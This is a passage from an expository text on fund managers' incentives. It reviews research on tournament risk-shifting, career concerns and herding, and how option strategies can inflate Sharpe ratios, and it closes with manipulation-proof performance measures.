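When Jans and Otten split the sample by period, they found that losers raised risk more than winners from 1989 to 1996, and that the reverse held from 1997 to 2003. Each result was significant for four of the five interim dates. Jans and Otten suggest that managers learned from Brown and colleagues' 1996 study, so leaders began to expect trailing managers to gamble and took more risk themselves.

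That explanation is hard to test, and the sorting bias could explain part of the switch more simply. In a falling market the bias makes winners seem to raise their risk, and British share prices fell in 2000, 2001 and 2002. The bias can't account for the whole second period, since prices rose in the late 1990s. But without a correction for first-half risk, the switch is weak evidence of what managers had learned. There is less evidence from outside the US and the UK. Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no sign of tournament behavior in a sample of global and international stock funds.

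### Which risk, and whose decision?

Managers who want to beat a benchmark care about how far their fund can move away from it. The usual measure is tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's:

tracking error = √(σ_f² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_fσ_b)

Here σ_f and σ_b are the volatilities of the fund and the benchmark, and ρ is the correlation between them. If both volatilities are 16 percent and the correlation is 0.98, the tracking error is 3.2 percent. If the manager then swaps some of the benchmark's shares for a few favorites of similar volatility, the correlation might fall to 0.90 while the fund's volatility stays at 16 percent. Tracking error rises to 7.2 percent, but Brown and colleagues' ratio stays at 1 and so does not detect the change.

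Chen and Pennacchi (2009) argued on theoretical grounds that tests should measure tracking error. They found that trailing funds increased it without necessarily becoming more volatile overall. A study that finds no effect on total volatility may therefore have measured the wrong kind of risk.

Volatility can also change without any decision by the manager. In 2008 a fund that kept exactly the same shares would have become much more volatile. One way around this is to use the fund's published holdings, as Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) did, to work out the risk that the manager intended:

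1. Measure the fund's volatility in the first half of the year from its actual holdings.
2. Take the holdings from the second half and calculate what they would have returned each week of the first half.
3. Divide the volatility of these hypothetical returns by the volatility from step 1.

Both figures in the intended ratio use share prices from the same months, so a change in the market can't affect it. If every share becomes 50 percent more volatile in July and the manager does nothing, the ordinary ratio is 1.5 but the intended ratio is 1. Kempf and colleagues found that managers' responses to rank varied over time with the balance between the reward for a good year and the danger of losing their jobs.

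A manager who sells a share because its prospects look poor will usually change the fund's volatility without meaning to. Cullen and colleagues tried to separate deliberate changes in risk from accidental ones, using the quarterly holdings of 3,142 US funds from 1991 to 2006. They calculated how much each share contributed to a fund's risk, sorted the shares into 20 groups by that contribution, and checked whether the manager's trades were related to it. A manager who buys mainly the shares that add most risk and sells those that add least is probably raising risk on purpose.

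Across all funds, risk drifted back toward normal levels, which is necessary for the sorting bias to occur. Among funds whose trades looked deliberate, risk did not drift back, and earlier performance did not predict whether it rose or fell. There was weak evidence that underperforming funds deliberately reduced total volatility, the opposite of gambling. Many more funds traded to reduce tracking error than to increase it.

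This test is demanding and could miss a fund that was gambling, because a manager who puts a large sum into two risky shares may not produce a clear pattern across 20 groups. The study also used quarterly holdings, which miss trades that managers opened and closed between reports. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that trailing managers as a group seek risk.

### Big leads and smaller risks

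To look more closely at leaders, Chen and colleagues modeled funds that compete for one prize and can choose any level of risk up to a limit. Trailing funds always choose the limit, while the leader plays safe only if its lead is big enough, and how big depends on the number of rivals. Suppose the rivals are tied and the leader is ahead by one standard deviation of each rival's remaining return. Against two rivals, the leader wins 71 percent of the time by taking no further risk and 63 percent by matching their risk. Against nine, playing safe wins only 21 percent of the time, because at least one rival will probably overtake the leader, while matching their risk wins 34 percent.

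Chen and colleagues tested this with daily returns covering 58,419 fund-years (one fund's record for one year). They divided US stock funds into 12 styles and treated each style in each year as a separate contest. Leaders were the top fifth of funds by return at the end of June, and trailers the bottom fifth. In the second half of the year, the annualized volatility of the funds in between typically fell by about 2 percentage points. Leaders' volatility fell by 0.42 points more than that, and trailers' by 0.34 points more.

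Trailing managers' extra caution contradicts both the model and the original tournament hypothesis, which predict that they will take more risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that these managers are afraid of being fired, an explanation discussed in a later section.

The averages hide large differences among leaders. The next table shows how the change in leaders' volatility, relative to lower-ranked funds, varied with rank and the start date of the final stretch.

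| Rank when the final stretch began | From July | From September | From December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | −1.90 | −1.96 | −2.27 |
| Next 5% | +0.01 | −0.42 | −1.14 |
| Next 10% | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.11 |

Changes are in percentage points of annualized volatility, measured against the January–June level. Funds in the top 5% cut their risk at every date, and those just below them cut theirs by more as the end of the year approached. The rest of the top 20% hardly changed their risk. The model predicts this pattern because a lead is safer when it is larger and when rivals have less time to catch up.

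Chen and colleagues estimate that volatility falls by 0.63 points for each extra point of lead. In their example, a fund 10 points ahead would cut its volatility by 6.3 points, but such leads are rare. In June, the median leader was only 1.5 points above the bottom of the leading group, and a leader at the 95th percentile was 3.35 points above it. The estimate implies that the leader at the 95th percentile cut its volatility by about 1.2 points more than the median leader.

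The sorting bias could also explain part of the result. A fund that was unusually volatile in the first half of the year is more likely to finish June near the top or bottom of the rankings. If its volatility then returns to normal, both leaders and trailers will appear to cut their risk, and those furthest from the middle will appear to cut it most. Chen and colleagues found this pattern at both ends. They reply that a mechanical return to normal should affect both ends equally, whereas the size of the gap mattered noticeably more for leaders.

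That argument shows that someone made a deliberate choice, but not whether it was the leaders or the trailers. Leaders may have cut risk by more than the return to normal explains, or trailers may have cut it by less because some of them were gambling. Controlling for first-half volatility, as Karoui and Meier recommend, would have helped separate these explanations, but the main regression doesn't do so.

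### Which findings survive

The broad claim that trailing funds raise their risk more than leading funds has weak support. Results vary with the period, the country and the method. Schwarz found this pattern after correcting for the most serious bias, but Busse, Goriaev and colleagues, and Cullen and colleagues did not find it after addressing other problems. Where the effect exists, it may be small. In Chen and colleagues' data, volatility fell by only 0.08 points less for trailing funds than for leading funds, and the funds' average volatility was 20 percent.

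There is better evidence that managers adjust risk in response to their own contracts. Lee and colleagues compared the effect of the contract with that of competition for inflows. When they included both a fund's distance from its benchmark and its return relative to the median fund of its style, only the distance from the benchmark predicted changes in risk. Adding an estimate of each fund's flow incentive, based on Chevalier and Ellison's method, did not improve the prediction. The result held when they left out any single year from 2000 to 2013 and when they used the intended-risk measure.

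Lee and colleagues also found three conditions under which the response was weaker. When they judged performance over 18 months instead of six, the effect on risk in the following six months was a third as large. Managers who owned part of their own fund shifted risk less, and those who had been in the job longer reacted less to a poor previous year. All three results match what theory predicts, but the funds chose their own arrangements, so the comparisons don't prove that a longer evaluation period would make a particular manager shift risk less.

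Funds with very large leads plausibly do lock them in, which fits Qiu's earlier result, though the doubt about mean reversion remains. These findings suggest that an overseer should look first at managers close to the cutoff for a bonus or a published list, and that a low rank alone is a poor warning sign.

### What risk shifting costs investors

Even if rank doesn't explain why a fund raises its risk, investors need to know how the fund performs afterwards. In *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009) studied 2,335 US stock funds from 1980 to 2006. They compared the volatility that a fund's latest holdings would have had over the previous 36 months with the fund's actual volatility over those months. If the latest holdings would have been much more volatile, the manager has moved into a riskier portfolio.

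In a given quarter, 27 percent of funds had raised or lowered their volatility by more than 2.5 percentage points. Average volatility was about 18 percent. The table compares the 13 percent of funds that had raised it by more than 2.5 points with the 41 percent that had changed it by less than 1 point.

| | Raised risk most | Stable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return, per year | −2.6% | −0.7% |
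| Chance of finishing in the top 1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Chance of finishing in the top 10% | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Chance of finishing in the bottom 10% | 17.7% | 7.1% |

Huang and colleagues ranked funds by their abnormal return over the next 12 months, which is the return left after allowing for a fund's exposure to the overall market and to small companies, cheap companies and recent winners. Raising risk nearly doubled a fund's chance of finishing in the top tenth and tripled its chance of reaching the top 1 percent, so it could be profitable for a company whose inflows depend on a high rank. Investors did worse by 1.9 percentage points a year. Funds that raised their volatility by more than 5 points did worse still, at about −3.7 percent a year.

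The gap could mean that managers gamble at investors' expense, or that bad managers tend to make erratic changes. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of an incentive by comparing funds that had more to gain from extra inflows with funds that had less. Among funds with above-median fees, 14.7 percent raised risk by more than 2.5 points, and their abnormal return was −2.9 percent a year. Among lower-fee funds, the figures were 10.5 percent and −1.2 percent. Earlier studies had found that inflows respond more sharply to performance at funds that are younger, smaller or part of a small family. These funds also raised risk more often and did worse afterward.

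A difference in skill between these groups doesn't easily explain the result, since expensive funds overall trailed cheap ones by only 0.03 percentage points a month. Funds did badly mainly after taking risk by concentrating on particular companies or industries, and much less so after taking it by reducing their cash or buying shares that move more with the market. Trading costs probably aren't the main cause, because the losses were mainly in funds that traded little.

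This evidence favors an incentive explanation over poor market timing, but it can't rule out overconfidence, because managers with too much faith in a few favorite shares would produce much the same record. Huang and colleagues' measure also includes every increase in risk, whether or not it was a response to rank, so the 1.9 points can't be attributed to tournaments alone. Lee and colleagues' estimate of $26 billion a year, mentioned earlier, uses the same method to measure risk shifting linked to bonus contracts and has the same uncertainty about cause.

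### A checklist for testing a record

These steps apply to a group of funds and, with small changes, to traders or business units. One manager's record is rarely enough for the test. Even with about 125 daily returns in each half-year, the ratio of the two periods' volatilities has a typical error of about 9 percent when the true risk hasn't changed, and more when markets are turbulent.

1. **Find out what pays.** Since 2005, US funds have had to describe how their portfolio managers earn their pay in a document called the Statement of Additional Information. Note the benchmark, the evaluation period and any penalty for falling short. Then list the outside rankings that could bring in money.
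2. **Choose the interim date before looking at the results.** Trying five dates at the 5 percent level gives up to a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm.
3. **Calculate risk from daily returns, then repeat with weekly or monthly ones.** If the answer changes, check for autocorrelation before believing either version.
4. **Measure tracking error as well as total volatility.** Use the benchmark in the manager's contract, not the one that fits the fund best.
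5. **Remove the market's part.** Apply the later holdings to the earlier period's prices, as in the intended-risk calculation.
6. **Compare like with like.** Set leaders beside trailers that had similar volatility in the first half, and check that the result holds in both rising and falling markets.
7. **Look at where the response is strongest.** An incentive should produce the biggest changes near the line that pays, and a mechanical return to normal should produce them among the funds that began with unusual risk.
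8. **Run the test where it should fail.** Assign each fund a random benchmark, or use managers whose pay doesn't depend on performance. If the pattern remains, the incentive didn't cause it.
9. **Follow the returns for at least a year.** Huang and colleagues' funds were still performing poorly four quarters after raising their risk. If the extra risk earned investors a fair return, the manager may have found a good opportunity, and the timing of the change deserves a question before an accusation.

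## Recognizing when outcome-based pay makes people too cautious

The trailing fund managers in Chen and colleagues' data became more cautious in the second half of the year, although a contest for rank gave them a reason to gamble. They also risked losing their jobs. Each result changes what employers and clients believe about a manager's ability, which affects future pay and employment. Economists call these effects career concerns. They exist even without a bonus in the contract, and they often make the payoff concave, because a manager can lose the job after a bad year but usually just keeps it after a good one.

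### How a result changes a reputation

Holmström set out the standard model in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which he wrote in 1982 and published in 1999. Nobody knows the manager's ability at the start, including the manager. Each year,

result = ability + effort + luck

Employers see only the result. They subtract the effort they expect and divide the remaining surprise between ability and luck. If ability and luck follow bell curves with standard deviations a and b, the share of the first year's surprise that employers attribute to ability is

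a²/(a² + b²)

Suppose that annual returns vary with ability by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and with luck by 6. Employers then attribute 9/45, or 20 percent, of a new manager's unexpected result to ability, so if the manager finishes 10 points below expectations, they lower their estimate of the manager's ability by 2 points. Later results change the estimate less because employers already know more about the manager. The share attributed to ability in year t is 1/(4 + t), which is about 7 percent in the tenth year, when the same bad result lowers the estimate by only 0.7 points. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's mathematics without changing the main results.

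New evidence can raise or lower an employer's estimate of a manager's ability, but on average the estimate stays the same. A risk-neutral manager whose pay rises linearly with estimated ability therefore loses nothing on average by being tested. A risk-averse manager prefers choices that reveal little about their ability, and so does a manager whose estimated ability is comfortably above the level at which the employer would replace them.

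Managers have less to fear from a gamble if their employer understands the risk beforehand. If a project doubles the role of luck to 12 points and the employer knows this, the employer attributes only 6 percent of the surprise to ability, so a 10-point shortfall lowers the estimate of the manager's ability by 0.6 points instead of 2. If the employer doesn't know, the shortfall still lowers the estimate by 2 points, and shortfalls of that size happen more often.

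### Failing alone and failing with the crowd

In Holmström's model, employers judge each manager separately. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another and ignore what they privately know. A small version of their model works as follows:

1. Two managers consider the same kind of project, one after the other. Half of all projects are good.
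2. Half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers read the same evidence, which points the right way 80 percent of the time. An unskilled manager's reading is a coin flip. Managers don't know which type they are.
3. The first manager acts on their own reading. The second sees that decision and then chooses.
4. Observers eventually learn whether the project was good, and judge how likely each manager is to be skilled.

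Suppose a good project earns $1.5 million and a bad one loses $1 million. The first manager gets a bad reading, which leaves a 35 percent chance that the project is good and an expected loss of $125,000, so the manager declines to invest. The second manager gets a good reading. The two readings cancel out, so the chance returns to 50 percent and investing has an expected gain of $250,000.

The table gives the chance that the second manager is skilled, as judged by observers who assume that the manager followed their own reading.

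| Second manager's choice | Project was good | Project was bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests alone | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Declines, like the first | 46% | 65% | 56% |

The second manager protects their reputation by declining, and the owner loses a worthwhile investment. If observers realize that second managers always copy the first, they learn nothing when one declines, and their estimate stays at 50 percent, which is still better for the manager than 33 percent.

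If both managers had invested and the project had failed, the estimated chance that the second was skilled would have been 46 percent, compared with 13 percent for failing alone. The same evidence can mislead two skilled managers, so a shared failure looks like bad luck. In this example, managers who disagree can't both be skilled, so disagreement is a bad sign for each of them even before anyone knows who was right.

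Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding needed this kind of shared evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that it generally doesn't, although shared evidence strengthens the motive to copy. If skilled managers receive independent readings, the second manager is indifferent between copying and not copying only when good and bad projects are equally common. If 40 percent of projects are good, for example, investing alone after the first manager declines gives an average reputation of 42 percent, and copying gives 48 percent.

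For the same reason, a manager with a bad reading follows a colleague who has invested. Career concerns therefore push people toward what others are doing, which may be risky. During a boom in technology shares, for example, managers may best protect their jobs by holding a lot of those shares.

Copying can also affect when people admit failure. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers keep a failing project going until an industry-wide shock forces some good projects to close as well, so their failure blends in. An employer who sees many failures reported in the same bad quarter should ask when the problems began.

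### Who departs from the standard choice

In Zwiebel (1995), *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, most managers may refuse an innovation that is better than the industry standard. Employers can accurately compare managers who use the standard method because those managers face the same shocks, but an innovator's result is harder to interpret.

Suppose an employer dismisses anyone who appears to be more than 10 points worse than average. With the standard method, the comparison has a typical error of 5 points. A new method improves every result by 2 points but raises the typical error to 10.

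| Manager's true ability | Chance of dismissal, standard method | Chance of dismissal, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points above average | Almost 0 | 0.3% |
| Average | 2% | 12% |
| 15 points below average | 84% | 62% |

Weak managers gain from trying a new method because it makes them harder to judge. Strong managers take almost no extra risk by trying one and can benefit from the better results, but average managers have good reason to stay with the standard method. Zwiebel likewise found that managers of very high and very low ability were the most likely to innovate.

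Prendergast and Stole (1996) predicted that young managers would be too bold and older managers too cautious. In their model, managers know how good their own information is, and a manager with better information should act on it more strongly. A young manager can therefore look well informed by making a large change. An older manager avoids large changes because they would imply that earlier decisions were mistaken. Managers can thus become bolder or more cautious with tenure, depending on whether employers see an unusual choice as a sign of confidence or of poor judgment.

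New managers may also have less to lose. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options*, a study of US mutual funds, describes new managers who choose short-term investments to find out quickly whether they are skilled. Their careers work like call options because those who do badly leave the industry, which limits their losses.

### What happens to bold fund managers and analysts

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 US stock fund managers between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if, by the following year, the manager had left the fund and was running less money elsewhere or none at all. This happened in 15.5 percent of cases. Some of these managers may have left by choice, but those who disappeared from the data had done worse than the rest, and few were near retirement age.

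A return 10 percentage points below average, after adjusting for market risk, raised the chance of termination by about 7 points for a 44-year-old manager and 14 points for a 34-year-old. This matches the prediction that employers learn more from each result when a manager is new.

Managers under 45 also had reason to be cautious because underperforming the market raised their chance of termination more than outperforming it lowered that chance. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that each point of return below the market raised the chance by 1.72 percentage points, while each point above lowered it by only 0.32. An even chance of finishing 10 points above or below the market therefore raised a young manager's chance of termination by an average of 7 percentage points compared with matching the market. They found no significant asymmetry for older managers.

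They then tested whether unusual choices affected the chance of termination among managers with similar returns. The table shows the extra chance, in percentage points, for a manager whose choices differed from those of similar funds by one standard deviation more than average.

| Unusual choice | Age 35, trailed market | Age 35, beat market | Age 45, trailed market | Age 45, beat market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
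| Mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Amount of risk unrelated to the market | +5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only the figures of 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 are statistically significant. An unusual portfolio therefore seems to make failure more damaging, but there is no sign that it makes success more rewarding for young managers. Younger managers did hold more conventional portfolios and take less risk unrelated to the market. The bend and the penalty for being unusual create slightly different incentives, however, since the bend encourages managers to track the market and the penalty encourages them to copy similar funds.

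Chevalier and Ellison couldn't observe bonus contracts, and they suggest other reasons why firms might treat older managers more gently, such as entrenchment. The reason doesn't matter much to a young manager deciding how much risk to take. But older managers also differ in experience, wealth and ability, so the difference in portfolios is weaker evidence than the difference in terminations.

Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, face similar pressure. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after controlling for accuracy, over bold ones. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

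The direction of an unusual forecast matters too, because employers may want something other than accuracy. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves than equally accurate colleagues. For analysts covering shares that their own firm had helped to sell, optimism mattered more and accuracy less.

### When trailing managers cut risk and when they raise it

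Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) compared the fear of dismissal with the hope of a bonus. When dismissal was the larger concern, managers who were behind at mid-year cut risk relative to leaders. When jobs were safer and pay mattered more, those behind raised risk to catch up. Both incentives tend to change with the market. In Chevalier and Ellison's data, terminations were least common in 1993, the best of the three years for the fund industry, and most common in 1994, the worst. A test that pools good and bad years could therefore find no effect even if managers respond strongly in each.

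*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* adds that the relationship between past performance and risk is roughly U-shaped. Managers far ahead of their peers are unlikely to lose their jobs, so they can take more risk. Managers far behind also take more, plausibly because they expect to lose their jobs anyway. Those in between, who could still lose their jobs, are the most careful. This pattern resembles Zwiebel's result and matches what Lee and colleagues found among the worst performers.

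### Fourth downs and other explanations for caution

In American football, a team has four attempts to advance the ball 10 yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball away, kick for a field goal, or "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, giving up the ball on the spot if it fails. In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), Romer showed that National Football League coaches often kicked when going for it would have given their team a better chance of winning.

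Suppose a team has a 50 percent chance of winning if it kicks. If it goes for it instead, its chance rises to 60 percent when the attempt succeeds, which happens 60 percent of the time, and falls to 40 percent when it fails. The average is 52 percent, so the coach should go for it. But if the coach dreads blame for a failed attempt as much as losing 5 percentage points of win probability, the 40 percent risk of failure weighs as much as losing 2 points, which cancels the gain. A coach who fears blame any more than that will kick.

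Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, could produce the same choice without any concern for reputation. Yang and Zhao (2023) interpret Romer's finding this way in *Risk-taking, loss aversion, and performance feedback in dynamic and heterogeneous tournaments*. Fourth-down decisions alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because a failed attempt is both a loss and an embarrassment.

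Asness and Brown think reputation best explains why hockey coaches replace the goalkeeper so late. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* reports their view that a coach who replaces the goalkeeper early and wins will look like a lucky gambler, while "losing ugly can be career suicide." They see the same problem for chief investment officers, who face sharp criticism when an unusual investment disappoints, even if it was a sensible choice.

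Football coaches have gone for it on fourth down more often in later seasons. A fixed dislike of losses doesn't easily explain this, but a shift in convention does, since a failed attempt stands out less when other coaches are also going for it. Better statistical advice could also explain the change, and both probably contributed.

Differences in information are a more serious rival explanation for herding. Suppose two colleagues have each acted on a favorable reading of a project that is right 65 percent of the time, and your own equally reliable reading is unfavorable. The project still has a 65 percent chance of being good, so copying them makes sense even if nobody is judging you. Similarly, inexperienced analysts may stay near the consensus because they know less.

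*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* reduces this problem by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. Its model predicts that people with a better reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and suffer less for a bad outcome. The results broadly support this prediction. An award might also improve analysts' access to information, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out the rival explanation. Loss aversion fits this pattern less well, because an award has no obvious effect on how much someone dislikes losses.

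### A rule for predicting the direction

Someone rewarded for outcomes has a reason to gamble when

(added chance of a top result × what it pays) > (added chance of a bad result × what it costs) + expected blame for acting differently

In Huang and colleagues' figures, raising risk was associated with a 6.5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing in the top tenth and a 10.6-point higher chance of finishing in the bottom tenth. If the added risk caused those differences, a manager would take it only if the reward for a top result were at least 1.6 times the penalty for a bottom one.

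Suppose a top result earns a bonus of $200,000, and a bad one adds a 30 percent chance of losing a job worth $1 million to the manager. The gamble then raises the manager's expected bonus by $13,000 and the expected loss from dismissal by $31,800, so the manager plays safe. At a firm that rarely dismisses anyone, the added chance of dismissal might be 5 percent. The expected loss then rises by only $5,300, and the manager gambles. An employer can therefore reduce caution by protecting people from bad results, but can easily go too far. Holmström and Ricart i Costa showed that insuring managers against poor assessments gives them an option-like contract and a reason to invest too much, so the firm may have to ration their capital.

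The risk of being blamed can make the manager cautious again. Chevalier and Ellison's estimates imply that an unusual mix of industries adds 2 to 4.5 percentage points to a 35-year-old manager's chance of termination, depending on whether the fund beats the market. On a job worth $1 million, that is an expected loss of $20,000 to $45,000, more than the $7,700 that the gamble would otherwise gain at the safer firm. The same manager may still take the risk if colleagues hold similar portfolios, or if a superior approved the plan in writing and will share the blame.

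## Choosing a performance measure that option strategies cannot game

A client who pays for raw returns pays managers to take risk, so most clients adjust returns for risk first. The best-known adjustment is the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe developed in 1966 to evaluate mutual fund managers. It uses excess returns, meaning a fund's returns above those of a safe asset such as Treasury bills:

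Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns

Another common measure is alpha, the part of a fund's average excess return that its exposure to a benchmark doesn't explain. Analysts estimate it by fitting a straight line to a plot of the fund's excess returns against the benchmark's. The slope, called beta, measures how strongly the fund moves with the benchmark. Alpha is the intercept, the fund's excess return on the line when the benchmark's is zero. Clients tend to read a high Sharpe ratio or a positive alpha as a sign of skill, but a manager can produce both by selling options.

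### Selling the best years

Suppose the safe asset earns nothing, and a share index gains 30 percent in the first year, gains 10 percent in the second and loses 10 percent in the third. A manager holds the index and each January sells call options that give the buyer any gain above 10 percent, receiving 3 percent of the fund's value for them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
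|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 30% | 10% | −10% | 10% | 16.3% | 0.61 |
| Index with calls sold | 13% | 13% | −7% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 0.67 |

The manager made no predictions, yet the fund has a higher Sharpe ratio than the index. The fund's beta is 0.5, so its exposure to the index accounts for 5 points of its average return, and the remaining 1.3 points count as alpha. But $100 invested in the index grew to $128.70, while $100 invested in the fund grew to $118.75.

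The trick works because unusually good years raise the standard deviation, which the Sharpe ratio uses as its measure of risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) show how large this effect can be by imagining an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better. In US data for 1981–1999, buying the better half and betting against the worse half returns about 64 percent a year in the typical industry, and no year loses money. Yet a fund that spreads its money equally across the industries has a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because some years are so much better than others.

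They also calculated how much a manager can raise the Sharpe ratio by selling options. For an index with an expected return of 15 percent, a volatility of 15 percent and a safe rate of 5 percent, holding the index alone gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling calls on 84 percent of the holding, at a strike close to the current price, raises it to 0.731. Selling both calls and puts raises it to 0.743, and no option strategy on the index can exceed 0.748. (A put is the right to sell at a fixed price, so whoever sells puts pays out when the market falls.) The strategy with the highest ratio earns modest, regular gains and occasionally loses a great deal.

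In 1998 the Dallas hedge fund Integral Investment Management boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account that Goetzmann and colleagues quote, the fund said it could lose money only if the shares behind its options fell by more than 30 percent. Part of its record seems to have come from selling puts on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

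Selling options doesn't always produce a convincing record. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, found that a version of holding the benchmark and selling options on it gives the highest ratio of alpha to its tracking error. If the options sell at the Black-Scholes price for the benchmark's actual volatility, the alpha can be large but so uncertain that it is negative almost half the time, and proving it statistically would take thousands of monthly returns. If buyers overpay, so that option prices imply more volatility than the benchmark has, the alpha can be both large and statistically significant.

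### Changing risk halfway through

A manager can also raise the Sharpe ratio by adjusting risk partway through the evaluation period. Suppose a strategy has an average excess return of 10 percent a year and a standard deviation of 20 percent, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The manager can scale the strategy up by borrowing or down by holding cash without changing its ratio. The last column assumes that the second half turns out as expected.

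| First half of the record | Risk in the second half | Sharpe ratio for the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Average 10%, standard deviation 5% | Normal | 0.69 |
| Average 10%, standard deviation 5% | One quarter of normal | 1.00 |
| Average −5%, standard deviation 20% | Normal | 0.12 |
| Average −5%, standard deviation 20% | Three times normal | 0.26 |

A manager can raise the Sharpe ratio by cutting risk after a smooth, lucky start, which preserves the smooth record, or by raising risk after a bad start, which makes the second half dominate the average. Goetzmann and colleagues proved that a manager whose average excess return so far is negative maximizes the ratio by borrowing as much as possible, although moderate borrowing captures most of the gain. Unlike a trailing contestant, this manager has no rivals to catch and gambles only because of how the ratio is calculated.

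Some managers can improve their Sharpe ratio without trading. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes return smoothing, in which a fund that holds assets with no regular market price reports a loss a little at a time. This lowers the standard deviation of its returns without changing the average.

### A measure built to resist gaming

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch asked what a score would need in order to resist all of these tactics. They published the answer in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). As Rácz sets them out, they imposed four conditions:

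1. The measure gives each fund a single number, so that a client can rank funds.
2. The number depends on percentage returns, not on the fund's size in dollars.
3. A manager with no special information can't raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, but an informed manager can.
4. The measure is consistent with the standard conditions for equilibrium in financial markets.

These conditions determine the shape of the measure. It must increase with returns, so that buying underpriced assets raises it, and it must be concave, so that borrowing or pointless risk doesn't raise it. It must add up a separate value for each period, so that an early gain or loss doesn't change the best choice later. Each period's value must be a power function of the return to satisfy the equilibrium condition.

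Let r be the fund's return in a period and r_f the safe asset's return, and write x for (1 + r)/(1 + r_f), the fund's growth relative to the safe asset. The power function is x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures aversion to risk. Averaging it over the record produces a number with no obvious meaning, so the last step converts it into an interest rate. A riskless fund that beat the safe asset by a constant annual rate Θ would grow relative to it by e^(ΘΔt) in each period, where Δt is the length of the period in years. Setting the riskless fund's power average equal to the real fund's gives

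e^((1−ρ)ΘΔt) = average of x^(1−ρ)

and taking logarithms gives the measure:

Θ = 1/((1−ρ)Δt) × ln(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + r_f)]^(1−ρ))

A score of 5 percent means that a client with risk aversion ρ would be as happy with the fund as with a riskless return of 5 percent a year above the safe rate. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, notes that the measure is very close to the risk-adjusted return that Morningstar uses to compare funds.

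For the index in the earlier table, with ρ = 3 and yearly returns, the three values of x^(−2) are 0.592, 0.826 and 1.235. Their average is 0.884, whose logarithm is −0.123, and dividing by −2 gives a score of 6.2 percent. For the fund that sold calls, the values are 0.783, 0.783 and 1.156, and the score is 4.9 percent. The index therefore ranks above the fund, the reverse of their order under the Sharpe ratio.

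### What the choice of ρ assumes

When returns are lognormally distributed, the measure deducts ρ/2 times the variance from the expected excess return. With an annual volatility of 20 percent, the deduction is 4 percentage points a year at ρ = 2 and 6 points at ρ = 3. Whoever chooses ρ therefore decides, on the client's behalf, how much extra return is needed to compensate for a given amount of risk.

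One way to set ρ is to choose the value at which an uninformed client would be content to hold the benchmark. If the benchmark's return is r_b, the value is

ρ = [ln E(1 + r_b) − ln(1 + r_f)] / Var[ln(1 + r_b)]

For the three-year index, this gives about 4.2. At that value the index still scores higher than the option seller, 4.8 percent against 4.3 percent. Above about 5.1 the option seller scores higher, because a client that cautious would rather hold something less risky than the index.

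If ρ doesn't fit the benchmark, managers can still game the measure. At ρ = 3, a manager could have scored 6.9 percent, compared with the index's 6.2 percent, without any skill, by borrowing to hold one and a half times as much of the index. Most applications use values between 2 and 4, which Rácz says correspond to portfolios holding between 1.75 and 0.75 times the benchmark. A client should therefore work out ρ from the benchmark in the contract before looking at any manager's score.

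### Using it on real funds

Comparing scores at different values of ρ can reveal suspicious records. The doubt ratio, which Rácz describes, uses the scores at ρ = 2 and ρ = 3 to work out how risk-averse a manager would have to be to choose such a portfolio. It is roughly

2 × average excess return / variance + 1

A fund that averages 0.8 percent a month above the safe rate with a standard deviation of 4 percent has a doubt ratio of 11. With a standard deviation of 1 percent, the ratio is 161, which would mean the manager was implausibly averse to risk. In a 2010 study of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests for manipulated returns also flagged about 80 percent of those. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove manipulation, since a manager with a real low-risk advantage would have one too.

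Alcock, Glascock and Steiner (2012), in *Manipulation in U.S. REIT Investment Performance Evaluation*, compared the measure with traditional ones for real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own property on behalf of shareholders. They found evidence consistent with managers using debt to manipulate the traditional measures, especially in more competitive property sectors, even though the law restricts these trusts much more tightly than it does hedge funds.

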